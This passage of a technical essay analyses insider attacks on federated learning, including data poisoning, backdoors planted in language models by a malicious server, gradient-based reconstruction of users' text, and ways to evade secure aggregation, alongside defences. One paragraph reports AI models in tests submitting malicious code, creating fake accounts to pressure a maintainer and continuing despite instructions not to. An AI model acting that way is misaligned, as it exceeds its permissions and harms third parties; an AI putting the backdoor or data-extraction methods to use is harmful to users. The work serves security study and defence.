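Attacking the training may also have a more lasting effect. Hostile code stops working when the company withdraws the release, but its effect on the model can last until someone retrains or replaces the model, provided it survives further training. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that the impact of poisoning clients once, before training begins, may quickly fade, while attackers who keep adapting their updates can affect the whole run.

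Poisoning a model is also easier to deny than writing hostile code, which stays in a version history under somebody's name. A model is a long list of numbers, and a loss of two or three points of accuracy could come from a poor choice of settings. Sanjaya and colleagues similarly note that a training program may break its differential privacy guarantee through malice or a programmer's error, and that such deviations are hard to detect. An insider who poisons the model by altering the client code has less deniability, because investigators can find the altered code. It is easier to deny damage done through a plausible setting, such as a bad learning rate chosen by a task author.

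The objection therefore replaces one of the most alarming scenarios, in which an app engineer uses federated learning to spy on users, with a simpler and worse one. The objection largely does not apply to the server operator or the patient saboteur.

### Cases on the public record

The closest known case to an insider attack on training comes from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, though it concerns the company's internal training rather than federated learning on users' phones. ByteDance confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern who it said had "maliciously interfered" with the training of an AI model (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern*). Social media posts claimed that the damage was up to $10 million and involved 8,000 graphics processors. ByteDance called such claims seriously exaggerated and said that its commercial projects and large models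 were unharmed. It then sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million (The Star, 2024, *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says*). According to TechNode (2024), the intern allegedly interfered in June and July 2024 because he or she was dissatisfied with how the company allocated resources. The allegations against the intern are ByteDance's, not a court's findings.

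According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network*, a jury convicted Davis Lu, a software developer in the United States, of intentionally damaging protected computers in March 2025, and he was sentenced to four years in prison. The department does not name the employer, but The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025), citing Cleveland.com, identifies it as Eaton, a power management company.

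Lu had worked there since 2007 and began the sabotage after a reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities and system access. By August 2019 Lu had used the remaining access to introduce code that crashed servers by endlessly creating new threads, and to delete colleagues' profile files. Lu had also written a kill switch that would lock out every user if the company disabled Lu's own account. It went off that September, when the company put Lu on leave, and affected thousands of users around the world. The case shows that sabotage can take effect after the saboteur loses access, even when it isn't built into a model. Lu could not plausibly deny involvement, however, because the switch's name was an abbreviation of "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", which refers to the company's account system.

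Pinduoduo, a Chinese shopping app with more than 750 million monthly users, shows how control of an app's releases can extend to the phones it runs on. *I've never seen anything like this*, a 2023 CNN investigation by Gan, Xiong and Liu, reports that researchers from three security firms independently examined a February 2023 version and found code that tried to gain more access to the phone than Android allows. One firm counted about 50 Android vulnerabilities that the app exploited, and another found that the app could push updates without an app store's review. A new version in March removed the exploits, but one researcher said the underlying code was still there and could be reactivated. Pinduoduo has rejected the accusation that its app is malicious.

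A current employee told CNN anonymously that the company had set up a team of about 100 engineers and product managers in 2020 to find and exploit such vulnerabilities. The team at first targeted only users in rural areas and smaller towns, to lower the risk of exposure. If that account is right, its members were not app insiders in the sense used here, because they did what their employer wanted. The case also supports the objection about federated learning, because the employee said the company took data directly from phones and used it to improve a machine-learning model for notifications and advertisements.

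No well-known public case involves an insider taking over a federated learning server. Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest that an app insider could do it, but they cite no example. The concern is based on what an insider's access allows. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because few outsiders can see what such servers run, and a company that found its model slightly worse might never suspect an attack.

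An AI coding agent could also be an insider. An agent with commit rights, meaning permission to add code to a project directly, has part of an engineer's access and might misuse it without anyone asking it to. *Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026), describes a July 2026 cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. A human maintainer refused the code. The report also notes that the testers had allowed internet access and switched off filters against misuse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later replayed the episode in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and the model continued the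 attack in every sample. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also completed an attack of this type in 29.2% of simulated runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In the July incident, Mythos 5 was an outsider to the project and needed a maintainer's approval. An agent with commit rights would need approval only if the project's rules required a person to approve each change.

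## What an attacker-run server can do to the model

Robust aggregation works only if the cohort contains enough honest clients and the server applies the aggregation rule. An insider who ships an altered release of the app can remove the honest majority, and an insider who runs the server can skip the rule. Losing the honest majority is enough to defeat the standard rules, even when the server is honest.

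### Sixty controlled clients out of a hundred

Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, define a rule's breakdown point as the smallest proportion of outliers that can make it fail. Without extra knowledge about the data, no rule can have a breakdown point above 0.5. If more than half of the updates agree on a false answer, the server cannot tell from the updates alone that the smaller group is honest.

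Suppose an honest server has a cohort of 100 clients and the attacker controls 60 of them. For one model parameter, the 40 honest clients send changes between −0.12 and −0.08, averaging −0.10. The attacker wants to raise the parameter by 5.

With a plain average, each of the 60 controlled clients sends +8.4, and the result is 0.6 × 8.4 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 5. The attacker could get the same average with a single client sending +509.9. *GuardFed* (2025) cites the general result that no linear combination of updates can tolerate even one hostile client.

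Under norm bounding, the attacker's influence grows gradually with the number of clients it controls, with no sharp threshold at one half. Suppose the server caps each update at 0.2 and the attacker controls 60 of the 100 clients. Those clients all send +0.2, and the average is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.1 = +0.08, so the parameter moves slightly in the wrong direction. With this cap, the attacker needs only 34 clients to reverse the direction. With ten, the parameter still falls by 0.07.

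The median of 100 values is the average of the 50th and 51st in order of size. If 60 clients send +5, those values fill places 41 to 100, so the median is 5. With 49 controlled clients, both middle values would come from honest clients, and the median would stay between −0.12 and −0.08.

Krum scores each update and keeps only the one with the lowest score. The score is the sum of the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other updates, where n is the cohort size and f is the assumed number of hostile clients. Krum requires n > 2f + 2, so with 100 clients f can be at most 48, and each score covers 50 neighbours. A controlled update has 59 identical copies, so its score is zero. An honest update has only 39 honest neighbours, so its score must include at least 11 controlled ones and comes to about 286. Krum therefore picks the attacker's update.

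| Rule | Condition it needs | Controlled clients it can tolerate out of 100 | Change with 60 controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | No hostile clients | 0 | +5 |
| Norm bounding, cap 0.2 | None fixed; the harm grows with the attacker's share | No sharp limit | +0.08 |
| Median | Hostile clients below half | 49 | +5 |
| Krum | n > 2f + 2 | 48 | +5 |

Adding a step to an aggregation rule can lower its breakdown point, the share of attacker-controlled clients it can tolerate. Wang and colleagues describe bucketing, which averages small random groups of updates before applying the main rule, to even out differences between clients' data. With groups of two, the breakdown point can fall from 0.5 to 0.25, because 25 attacker-controlled clients out of 100, each in a different pair, would contaminate half of the 50 pairs.

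*Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that these conditions apply to each cohort, not to the whole population. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) adds that random selection can produce a cohort with a hostile majority even when most clients are honest. If an attacker controls 40% of a large population, about one in six cohorts of ten will have a hostile majority, but this is very rare in cohorts of 300.

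Staying below the limit doesn't guarantee safety. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) broke 13 backdoor defences while controlling at most four of 20 clients, and sometimes only one. Their attacker knew the server's rule, its settings and every honest update in advance. An outsider is unlikely to know all of this, but an insider could read the rule and its settings in the server's code. Fenaux and colleagues' own defence filters out updates that lie far from the others, then fine-tunes the model on a small clean dataset to remove any weaker backdoors that remain. Three versions withstood every attack tested, with at most eight hostile clients out of 20. The defence still needs an honest server, because the server holds the clean data and does the fine-tuning.

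### Fake hospitals in a simulated federation

Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, tested what happens as the share of fake clients approaches and passes one half. They divided 546,028 admissions from one hospital system among ten simulated hospitals and trained a small model to predict which patients would die in hospital. Training ran for 50 rounds, with all current participants included in each round. From round 10, between 2 and 15 fake hospitals joined, making up 17%, 33%, 50% or 60% of the participants.

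The researchers scored each model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient who died as higher-risk than a random patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5. Without an attack, the model scored about 0.87 with a plain average and 0.89 with the median.

In the most realistic attack, each fake hospital trained on real records with the outcomes reversed, so its updates resembled honest ones in size. The average scores over three runs were:

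| Rule | 5 fakes (33%) | 10 fakes (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Median | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.879 | 0.191 |
| Krum | 0.889 | 0.113 |
| Norm clipping | 0.737 | 0.202 |
| FoolsGold | 0.893 | 0.892 |

The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging. Scores far below 0.5 mean that the model ranked patients backwards because it had learned from the reversed records.

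A cruder attack, in which every fake sent the same random update, had similar results. The plain average fell to 0.826 with two fakes and 0.568 with five. The median still scored 0.892 with five fakes but fell to 0.500 with ten, when Krum and the trimmed mean also failed. Norm clipping withstood slightly more fakes, scoring 0.880 with ten and 0.435 with fifteen. The study capped every update at the median length for the round, so the fakes determined the cap once they were a majority.

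FoolsGold compares clients' past updates and gives little weight to clients whose updates are too similar, assuming that fake clients with a common goal will send similar updates. When the fakes sent identical updates, FoolsGold gave them no weight and the model scored 0.888, even with 60% fakes.

The researchers then added separate random noise to each fake's update. If the noise is σ times as large as the shared part, the expected similarity between two fakes is roughly 1 / (1 + σ²). At σ = 1, the similarity fell from 1 to 0.5, and the fakes became less alike than the honest hospitals, whose updates all reflected the same medical patterns. FoolsGold then treated the honest hospitals as the suspicious group. Five fakes held about a third of the weight at round 10 and all of it by round 26, and the score fell to 0.464.

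No single noise level beat every aggregation rule. With ten fakes, low noise (σ of 0.1 or 0.3) defeated the median but not Krum or FoolsGold. An attacker would therefore want to know which rule the server uses, and anyone with access to the server's code can find out.

Tertulino and colleagues propose admitting only hospitals that hold a credential from an authority such as a licensing board. This kept out every fake hospital, and the score stayed at 0.873 however many there were. It could not stop accredited hospitals from misbehaving. When the two largest reversed their own records, the score was 0.411 with plain averaging but 0.893 with the median, as eight honest hospitals remained. An insider's altered app would be harder to handle than fake or misbehaving hospitals, because it runs on genuine phones with valid credentials and can reach most of them.

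Keeping a small clean dataset can help a server protect the model even when most clients are malicious. In FLTrust, a defence that Tertulino and colleagues discuss, the server scores each client's update against such a dataset. Hospitals would have to give the server representative patient records, which federated learning was supposed to avoid. The defence also makes the server's honesty even more important.

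### When the attacker runs the server

An honest server computes the next model from the updates:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + R(Δ₁, …, Δₙ)

Here R is the aggregation rule, with the server's learning rate left out. A malicious server can ignore the right-hand side and send out any list of numbers of the correct length. It doesn't need to control any clients, so the breakdown point of R no longer matters.

The attacker may prefer a less blatant method. *PRoVeFL* (2026) lists several, such as giving chosen clients more weight, dropping honest updates, changing updates before combining them, and favouring updates from colluding clients. The resulting model would still come partly from real training.

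Surveys don't always list the server as a source of attacks that damage or steer the model. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) states that a hostile server can change the model's parameters directly, but its overview table attributes such attacks only to participants.

If a malicious server alters the model in the middle of training, later updates from honest clients may partly undo the change. The attacker can repeat the change every round or alter the final model just before release.

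An outsider who controls 0.01% of the clients has much less influence on the model. If the server caps updates at length τ and weights clients equally, the outsider can push the average by about 0.0001τ per round. Over 3,000 rounds the pushes add up to about 0.3τ, which is less than the largest update a single phone can send, and honest training may cancel some of that. This is consistent with the small accuracy losses that Shejwalkar and colleagues measured with capped updates, although a narrow backdoor might need only a small push.

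The server's operator can change the model by any amount in one round, choose when to do it, and decide which users receive the changed model. Without secure aggregation, the operator also sees the honest clients' updates, which can help it make a backdoor that is hard to notice.

### Planting a backdoor without the clients' data

Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Aggregator Cheats*, studied an attacker who runs the server and wants to insert advertising into a question-answering model. The attacker wants the finished model to answer normally unless the user's question contains a chosen phrase, such as a request for a clinic. The model should then recommend a particular clinic as part of an otherwise sensible answer.

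The server, which the paper calls the aggregator, knows the general subject of the training data, sets the training options and sees the clients' updates, but not their data. It distributes models and averages updates as it should, then secretly retrains the final model before release. Zhu and colleagues describe the server as following the protocol, but that description fits only the steps before the retraining.

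They first asked why the server couldn't simply write its own training examples. On one medical dataset, they compared three sources of examples and had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, grade the answers out of ten. A model without a backdoor scored 7.69.

| Source of the attacker's examples | Backdoor success | Grade on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented by a language model | 93% | 4.67 |
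| A different public medical dataset | 32% | 5.75 |
| The clients' own data | 95% | 7.47 |

Only the clients' own data produced a reliable backdoor without making ordinary answers noticeably worse. The server therefore needs similar examples, which it can make using the clients' updates. It works out from a sample of updates which words the clients' texts probably contained, without having to reconstruct anyone's exact text. A second language model turns those words into plausible questions and answers, some of which include the trigger phrase and the advertisement. The server then retrains the final model on this mixture.

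Zhu and colleagues tested four models with seven to eight billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Command R families. They used three medical datasets, one on mental health and one on law, each with 100 test questions. Most experiments had four clients.

The detailed results vary more than the abstract's figure of nearly 100% success suggests. In the main experiments, the backdoor worked on 88 to 100% of triggered questions with Llama and 75 to 100% with Qwen. On the medical dataset in the table above, Llama's ordinary answers scored 7.41 or 7.04, depending on which language model wrote the examples. With Llama, analysing 5% of the updates was enough to reach success rates of 90 to 100%. When users phrased the trigger differently, the backdoor still worked 84 to 92% of the time. In one representative run, the attack added about an hour and a half of computing to nine minutes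 of normal aggregation.

They also tried four defences:

- **Noise on the updates.** The backdoor still worked at least 95% of the time. The noise was too light to count as practical differential privacy, but it cut the grade of a model without a backdoor from 7.69 to 3.69. Heavier noise disrupted training even more.
- **Secure aggregation.** The attack succeeded 98 to 100% of the time using only the sum of the updates. With four or six clients, a sum hides much less than it would with thousands of phones, which the experiments did not cover.
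- **A check on the size of changes.** The final, secret retraining changed the model 2.4 to 2.9 times as much as a normal round did, which clients could detect. An attacker who expected this check could make a smaller change.
- **Further training by the client.** After 20 small training steps on a client's own data, the success rate fell from 95% to 80%. After 100 steps, which used 500 question-and-answer pairs, it was 8%.

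Noise and secure aggregation protect the updates, but this attack alters the model after the server has combined them. Proofs of correct aggregation address that step more directly.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious server often has easier options, such as editing the model directly or changing the model's instructions when it answers users. Their result matters most for an insider who controls training but not the service that runs the finished model. It also shows that keeping data on clients' devices doesn't prevent a server from tailoring a backdoor to that data.

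### What clients and outside evaluators could notice

The simplest warning sign is a loss of accuracy. An outside evaluator could test each release of a keyboard model on the same collection of text. If the model's first suggestion is normally right about 16% of the time, the evaluator could reliably detect a drop of one percentage point with separate tests of roughly 25,000 words per release, but the tests would not show what caused it.

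A well-made backdoor may not reduce accuracy at all. Fenaux and colleagues point out that an attacker has to preserve accuracy, because otherwise the company will notice and won't deploy the model. Chen and colleagues advise companies to watch for unusual swings in accuracy during training as well as for lower accuracy. A server that alters only the final model would cause no such swings, but it would make one unusually large change to the model. A hospital that has kept earlier models could look for that change, but a phone that joins a single round has no earlier model to compare with.

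A malicious server could send a backdoored model to a few targeted users and a clean one to everyone else, including evaluators, though clients might discover that their models differ. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021) shows that secure aggregation doesn't prevent a server from sending clients different models, which also threatens privacy.

Clients can detect a server that sends them different models by comparing hashes, short fingerprints that change if any part of the model changes. *Flamingo* (2023) builds this comparison into secure aggregation. Each client in a pair generates a mask for its update from the pair's shared secret and the hash of the model it received. The masks cancel in the sum only if everyone has the same model; otherwise, the server gets noise.

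The method works only during training, and it doesn't detect a server that sends the same backdoored model to everyone. After release, hashes may differ only because the company is still testing a new model on some users.

Finding a backdoor without knowing its trigger is much harder. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that when the trigger is an artificial pattern, only the attacker's side knows it. If the trigger is a sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10¹⁶ possible sequences, and testing a million per second would take more than 300 years. A cleverer search might be faster, but an evaluator who finds nothing still can't conclude that the model is clean.

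Some triggers are easier to find because the attacker wants ordinary users to set them off. An evaluator of a medical model might well ask it to suggest a clinic, and would become suspicious if it kept recommending the same one. The attacker could make the trigger rarer, but the attack would then reach fewer people.

Clients can also weaken a backdoor they haven't found by training the model further, which had this effect in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. A hospital could do this with its own software and records. On a phone, the app would normally supply the training code, so further training offers little protection if the same insider controls the app.

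## What an attacker-run server can learn about users

An attacker who runs the server can also reconstruct the text a phone trained on from the update it sends. Secure aggregation and distributed differential privacy are meant to prevent this, but both depend on assumptions about the server that clients usually cannot check, such as that it sends everyone the same ordinary model and fills each cohort mostly with honest clients.

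### How an update gives away the data behind it

Most neural networks contain fully connected layers. Each neuron in such a layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results and then adds a constant, the bias. For an input x, neuron i computes

zᵢ = wᵢ · x + bᵢ

The gradient of the loss ℓ has one part for the weights and one for the bias. The chain rule gives

∂ℓ/∂wᵢ = (∂ℓ/∂zᵢ) x

∂ℓ/∂bᵢ = ∂ℓ/∂zᵢ

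The gradient for the weights is therefore the input itself multiplied by a single number, and the gradient for the bias is that number. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers the input exactly:

x = (∂ℓ/∂wᵢ) / (∂ℓ/∂bᵢ)

Suppose a client trains on one record with the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and ∂ℓ/∂zᵢ is −0.4. The server receives weight gradients of −0.08, −0.20 and −0.36 and a bias gradient of −0.4, and recovers the record by dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient. It needs only one neuron with a nonzero bias gradient. After a single training step, the client's update is this gradient multiplied by −η, so the learning rate η cancels out in the division.

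Training on several records at once hides them, because the client sends only their average gradient. Suppose the batch also contains a record with the values 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, for which ∂ℓ/∂zᵢ is −0.1. The division now gives 0.28, 0.42 and 0.78, a weighted average of the two records that matches neither. Taking several training steps before uploading hides the records further, because each step changes the model used to compute the next gradient.

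An honest-but-curious server can try to reconstruct a batch by trial and error. It invents data, computes the gradient that the data would produce, and adjusts the data until that gradient matches the one the client sent. According to *No More Guessing*, the quality of such reconstructions still falls sharply for batches of more than 256 photographs. A malicious server can do better because it also chooses the model on which the client computes the gradient.

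### Models that make updates carry the data

After each layer, many networks apply a function called ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A record that gives a neuron a negative value adds nothing to that neuron's gradient. A server can therefore choose weights so that only one or two records in a batch activate each neuron. The division then gives real records instead of blends.

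*Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) describes three early attacks of this kind from 2021 and 2022. One added a fully connected layer to the model to capture the inputs. Another, called trap weights, kept the architecture and changed only the weights, so that fewer examples activated each neuron. The third magnified the gradient of a single example over several rounds. By 2023 other researchers had extended the approach to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. An app that accepts only a fixed architecture blocks the added layer but not the changed weights.

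*No More Guessing*, from April 2026, presents an attack that identifies which reconstructions are real. An attacker can see whether a reconstructed photograph is right, but can't check a reconstructed row of census figures the same way, because a blend of two people's ages and incomes looks like a plausible third person.

The server gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights but a different bias. Each neuron then activates for the records on one side of a boundary, and the boundaries are parallel. When the server rescales the gradients of two neighbouring neurons and subtracts them, only the records in the slice between their boundaries remain. An empty slice gives zero, so the server stops searching there. In the next round, it divides the occupied slices more finely and draws new random weights for the last layer. It then tests whether the old gradient of a slice is a weighted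 sum of the new gradients of its parts. If so, each occupied part contains exactly one record. Two records sharing a part would pass this test only if both random models weighted them in the same ratio, which in theory has a probability of zero. Rounding errors can still interfere, and they prevented full recovery on one dataset of motion readings from smartphones.

In the main experiment, a client held 2,048 census records from California. The server recovered all of them in 11 rounds and confirmed them all by round 12. An older attack on the same data had found nearly 1,000 correct records after four rounds, but also about 430 false ones that the attacker could not tell apart from the correct ones.

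The attack needs a fully connected ReLU network, and the attacker must know the possible range of each input. The experiments used a network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer. In the main experiment, the client computed a single gradient over all its data in every round and returned with the same data about a dozen times. This setup fits a hospital better than a phone, which would probably take part only once unless the server kept choosing it.

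When clients took several steps per round, as in Federated Averaging, the attack recovered between 259 and 863 of 1,024 records after 30 rounds. Up to a fifth of the records it appeared to recover were false. The attack did worst when the client took 40 steps per round. The learning rate in this test was only 0.0001, and the larger steps of ordinary training would probably hide more of the records.

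### Fine-tuning a large language model

Training a large language model from scratch on phones is impractical. The usual approach is to start with a pretrained model, freeze it and train a small addition. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the addition to a weight matrix W is the product of two thin matrices:

W + BA

The client trains only A and B. If W is a 768 × 768 matrix and the rank (the narrow dimension of A and B) is 4, the client trains 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824. Earlier research suggested that sending so many fewer numbers would also improve privacy.

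*MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) showed that a malicious server can still recover the text if it also supplies the pretrained model. Language models split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represent each token as a list of numbers. The server alters the pretrained model so that these lists pass through its layers almost unchanged. It also marks each position in the sentence so strongly that the token in one chosen position dominates each column of the gradient for B. The server then divides each column by a known constant, subtracts the position mark and looks up the token. In the main tests, the server recovered as many tokens from each layer as the rank, so at rank 4 it could read 16 tokens from four layers.

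For single texts of 16 tokens, recovery was perfect or nearly perfect on three of four models from the BERT and RoBERTa families, and above 90% on the other. For larger batches, the server gets the average of the tokens in each position and searches the vocabulary for the best matches. Across five datasets, it recovered these shares of the tokens:

| Texts per batch | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|
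| 8 | 98 to 100% |
| 16 | 86 to 91% |
| 32 | 60 to 66% |
| 64 | 42 to 52% |

The search shows which tokens appeared in each position but not which ones belonged to the same text. Gboard's next-word model learned from about 400 sentences per user, so one phone's data can be much larger than these batches.

MineGrad does not keep the model useful, so a client that tested the model could detect the attack. But phones train in the background, and the attack needs only one round. Clipping the gradients to 1 stopped the attack, but adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 did not, nor did deleting the smallest 99% of the gradient's entries. Differential privacy normally begins by clipping each update, so a system that uses it may resist the published version of MineGrad even if the noise alone would not. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, reduced recovery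 to about 60% at a rate of 0.4.

A server can sometimes reconstruct users' training data without altering the model. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that an honest-but-curious server can carry out. The possible attackers include a "rogue employee of a server company". The clients trained adapters, small modules between the model's frozen layers that squeeze the signal through a narrow layer and expand it again. One adapter sits directly after the layer that turns tokens into numbers.

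The server divides that adapter's weight gradients by its bias gradients to get blends of the tokens in the batch. Because it cannot separate the blends directly, it uses its own copy of the frozen model to check, for every token in the vocabulary, whether some combination of the blends produces that token. The matches form an unordered bag of words. The server then builds sentences from the bag, discards the ungrammatical or nonsensical ones, and checks the rest against the gradients of a later adapter.

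With Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, the attack recovered nearly all the text in batches of 128 on all three datasets. With the older GPT-2 Large, it did about as well in batches of up to 32 texts, but at 64 it recovered nothing on two of the datasets. The width of the adapter is a better explanation for this difference than GPT-2's one-way attention, in which each token takes account only of earlier ones. Chen, Luo and colleagues suggest that one-way attention may be responsible, but Qwen has it too. Their mathematics supports the width explanation by showing that the attack cannot recover more distinct tokens than the adapter's narrow layer has neurons. In these experiments that limit was 640 for GPT-2 Large and 1,792 for Qwen.

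Noise strong enough to stop this attack also made the model unusable. The paper's text and its results table are inconsistent about how much noise is needed, but both show that a noise multiplier of 0.01 had no effect and a multiplier of 2 stopped the attack almost completely. In the test, the server added the noise to the combined updates, which would not protect users from the server itself.

These attacks work best on a single client's update. Secure aggregation hides that update in a sum of clients' updates, so the attacker first has to isolate it.

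### Sending different models to different clients

*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* shows how a server can get around secure aggregation without breaking the cryptography. Secure aggregation keeps each client's update secret, but the update depends on the model the client received, and the server chooses that model.

The server sends the ordinary model to one target and a "dead" model to everyone else. In the dead model, the attacker has set the weights and biases so that no input can activate the neurons of a crucial layer. ReLU then gives zero whatever the data, the gradient is zero as well, and the model stays the same however long the client trains it. If client 1 is the target, the sum is

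Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ = Δ₁ + 0 + … + 0 = Δ₁

The secure sum is now one person's update, except for the bias of the final layer, which the server cannot isolate this way. That bias is a tiny fraction of the model, and the server can ignore it when reconstructing the data.

The size of the cohort makes no difference, because if all but one of the updates are zero, a sum of 10,000 reveals as much as a sum of ten. The attacker doesn't need to control any clients and needs only one round per target. The server can also combine the two methods by sending the target a crafted model instead of the ordinary one. Sami and colleagues did this with MineGrad and read the texts of two targets from the same sum. They recovered every token of 16-token texts and about 80% of the tokens they targeted in 32-token texts. The results were the same with 25 clients as with 100.

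The clients with dead models could easily detect the attack, since an all-zero update is very unusual. If their apps refused to continue, too few clients would remain for the server to unmask the sum. The target gets no such warning because its own model looks normal.

A less conspicuous version of the attack lets the server find out a single fact, such as whether the target's phone holds a particular photograph. The server trains the target's model so that two chosen parameters receive a gradient only if that photograph is in the batch. It sends the other clients models in which those two parameters never receive a gradient, while everything else trains normally. The server then checks the two parameters in the sum of the clients' updates to see whether the photograph was present. In tests on three image datasets, the result was correct about 99% of the time for batches of up to 128 pictures,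 and more than 96% of the time in the worst setting. The only errors were false alarms, often caused by similar pictures. To train the target's model this way, the attacker needs a copy of the photograph and a collection of other images. Clients would struggle to notice the attack because the two parameters were about 0.0007% of the network and honest training also produces many zero gradients.

Sending clients different models fails if they can confirm that they all received the same one, for example through masks that depend on the model's hash. Distributed differential privacy also weakens the attack. A client whose dead model produces an all-zero update still adds its share of noise, so the sum contains the target's update plus the full amount of noise. The attacker has to control the other clients to remove that noise.

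### Surrounding one client with controlled clients

A malicious server can choose a cohort in which the attacker controls every client except the target. The server can then recover the target's update by subtracting the other clients' known updates from the secure sum. *Eluding Secure Aggregation* leaves this attack out because it assumes a trustworthy registry of clients' identities. Boenisch and colleagues object that a server that enrols devices can add its own to the registry.

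Controlled clients also defeat distributed differential privacy, because its noise is a joint effort. Suppose the designers want the sum to contain noise with variance s². Each of the n clients adds independent noise with variance s²/n. Independent variances add up, so the total is

n × s²/n = s²

If m controlled clients add no noise, the variance that remains is

(n − m) s²/n

and the standard deviation, which measures the typical size of the noise, is s√((n − m)/n). A controlled client could add its share as required and it would make no difference, since the attacker knows that noise and can subtract it. For a cohort of 1,000, the standard deviation falls as follows:

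| Honest clients | Controlled clients | Standard deviation of the remaining noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | s |
| 500 | 500 | 0.71s |
| 100 | 900 | 0.32s |
| 10 | 990 | 0.10s |
| 1 | 999 | 0.032s |

With one honest client, the noise is about 32 times smaller than planned, and the formal guarantee weakens by more than that factor. If the full noise gave the target an epsilon of 1 for the round, with δ at one in a million, the formula for Gaussian noise gives an epsilon of roughly 60 for the remaining noise, and the resulting bound of e⁶⁰ provides no protection.

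Boenisch and colleagues tested the attack with a slightly more cautious rule, in which each client adds variance s²/(n − 1), and with trap weights to separate the target's data. In one experiment, 50 clients each trained on 20 small colour photographs. The researchers varied how many of the 50 were honest and counted how many of the target's photographs the server could isolate from the others:

| Honest clients, including the target | Target's photographs isolated |
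|---|---|
| 1 | 87% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 5 | 63% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 30 | 13% |
| 40 | 0% |

(The paper's text gives 95% for the first row.) The attacker therefore doesn't have to control every other client, but each additional honest client weakens the attack by adding noise and mixing in its own data.

An isolated photograph still contains the target's own noise. Trap weights also help the server reduce this noise, because they make the same photograph appear in the gradients of many neurons. In a batch of 100, some photographs appeared up to 70 times across 1,000 neurons. The server can group similar reconstructions and average them, and averaging 70 copies with independent noise makes the noise about eight times smaller. The attack also recovered text from film reviews, but it sometimes failed when the model already classified a review correctly, because the gradient was then so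 small that even weak noise obscured it.

Clipping is a less dependable defence than the MineGrad result suggests, because the cap applies to a whole layer's gradient, not to each neuron's share of it. Boenisch and colleagues sketched a model in which a few neurons receive nearly all of the gradient. The total stays under the cap, and the server can recover the photographs behind those neurons with little noise, while noise hides the rest. They demonstrated this only on a small two-layer network.

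### Why this attack suits an app insider

A company that runs a federated learning system can feasibly add its own devices to it. According to Boenisch and colleagues, Google researchers once added 189 devices to Gboard's live training for a research project. That many could fill every place but one in a cohort of 190, leaving a single user's phone, and a typical cohort of a few hundred would need somewhat more. Boenisch and colleagues also cite research showing that two or three employees are generally enough to approve a code change, and suggest that such a group could collude, without the company's approval, to misuse the server's power over cohorts and models.

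An insider with access to both the app and the server has an easier way to get controlled clients. If an app has 100 million installations, releasing an altered version to 1% of them gives the insider a million controlled clients, all genuine phones. The insider can already read the text on those phones, so the attack matters for the other 99 million, which still run the unaltered app. When any of these checks in, the server can select it and fill the rest of the cohort with altered phones.

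Controlling the app would not be enough, because the attacker also needs the server's power to choose the cohort. If an honest server picked 6,500 phones at random after the altered release had reached 90% of users, the cohort would still include about 650 honest clients. In the 50-client experiment, 40 honest clients were enough to stop the server from isolating a single photograph.

The attack is also slow. It exposes one person per round, so at three minutes a round, a single training task could expose 480 people a day. That makes it poorly suited to mass surveillance but practical for spying on chosen people, provided the attacker can recognise their phones. Gboard's phones check in without identifying their users, so the attacker would need another way to recognise them, such as an IP address. The server can run normally in all other rounds, so the finished model may show no sign of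 the attack.

Clients could resist if they had a say in who joins the cohort, or a reliable way to count the honest clients in it. Each client could also add the full variance s² itself, which would protect the target whoever else was in the cohort. But with 1,000 honest clients, the noise in the sum would have variance 1,000s². Its standard deviation would be about 32 times what the designers wanted, and the model would learn much less from the sum.

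## Letting clients check the server with cryptography

The server can surround one client with clients the attacker controls because it picks the cohort and nobody can check its choice. It also combines the updates and may add the noise, all inside one organisation, and this is just as hard to check. Researchers have designed a separate defence against each of these powers. Nearly all of these defences need something outside the insider's reach, such as a key registry or a second server.

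### Taking the choice of cohort away from the server

*Lotto* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) replaces the server's choice of clients with a lottery in which each phone draws its own number. If 1% of all clients are hostile, about 1% of each cohort should be too, whatever the server does.

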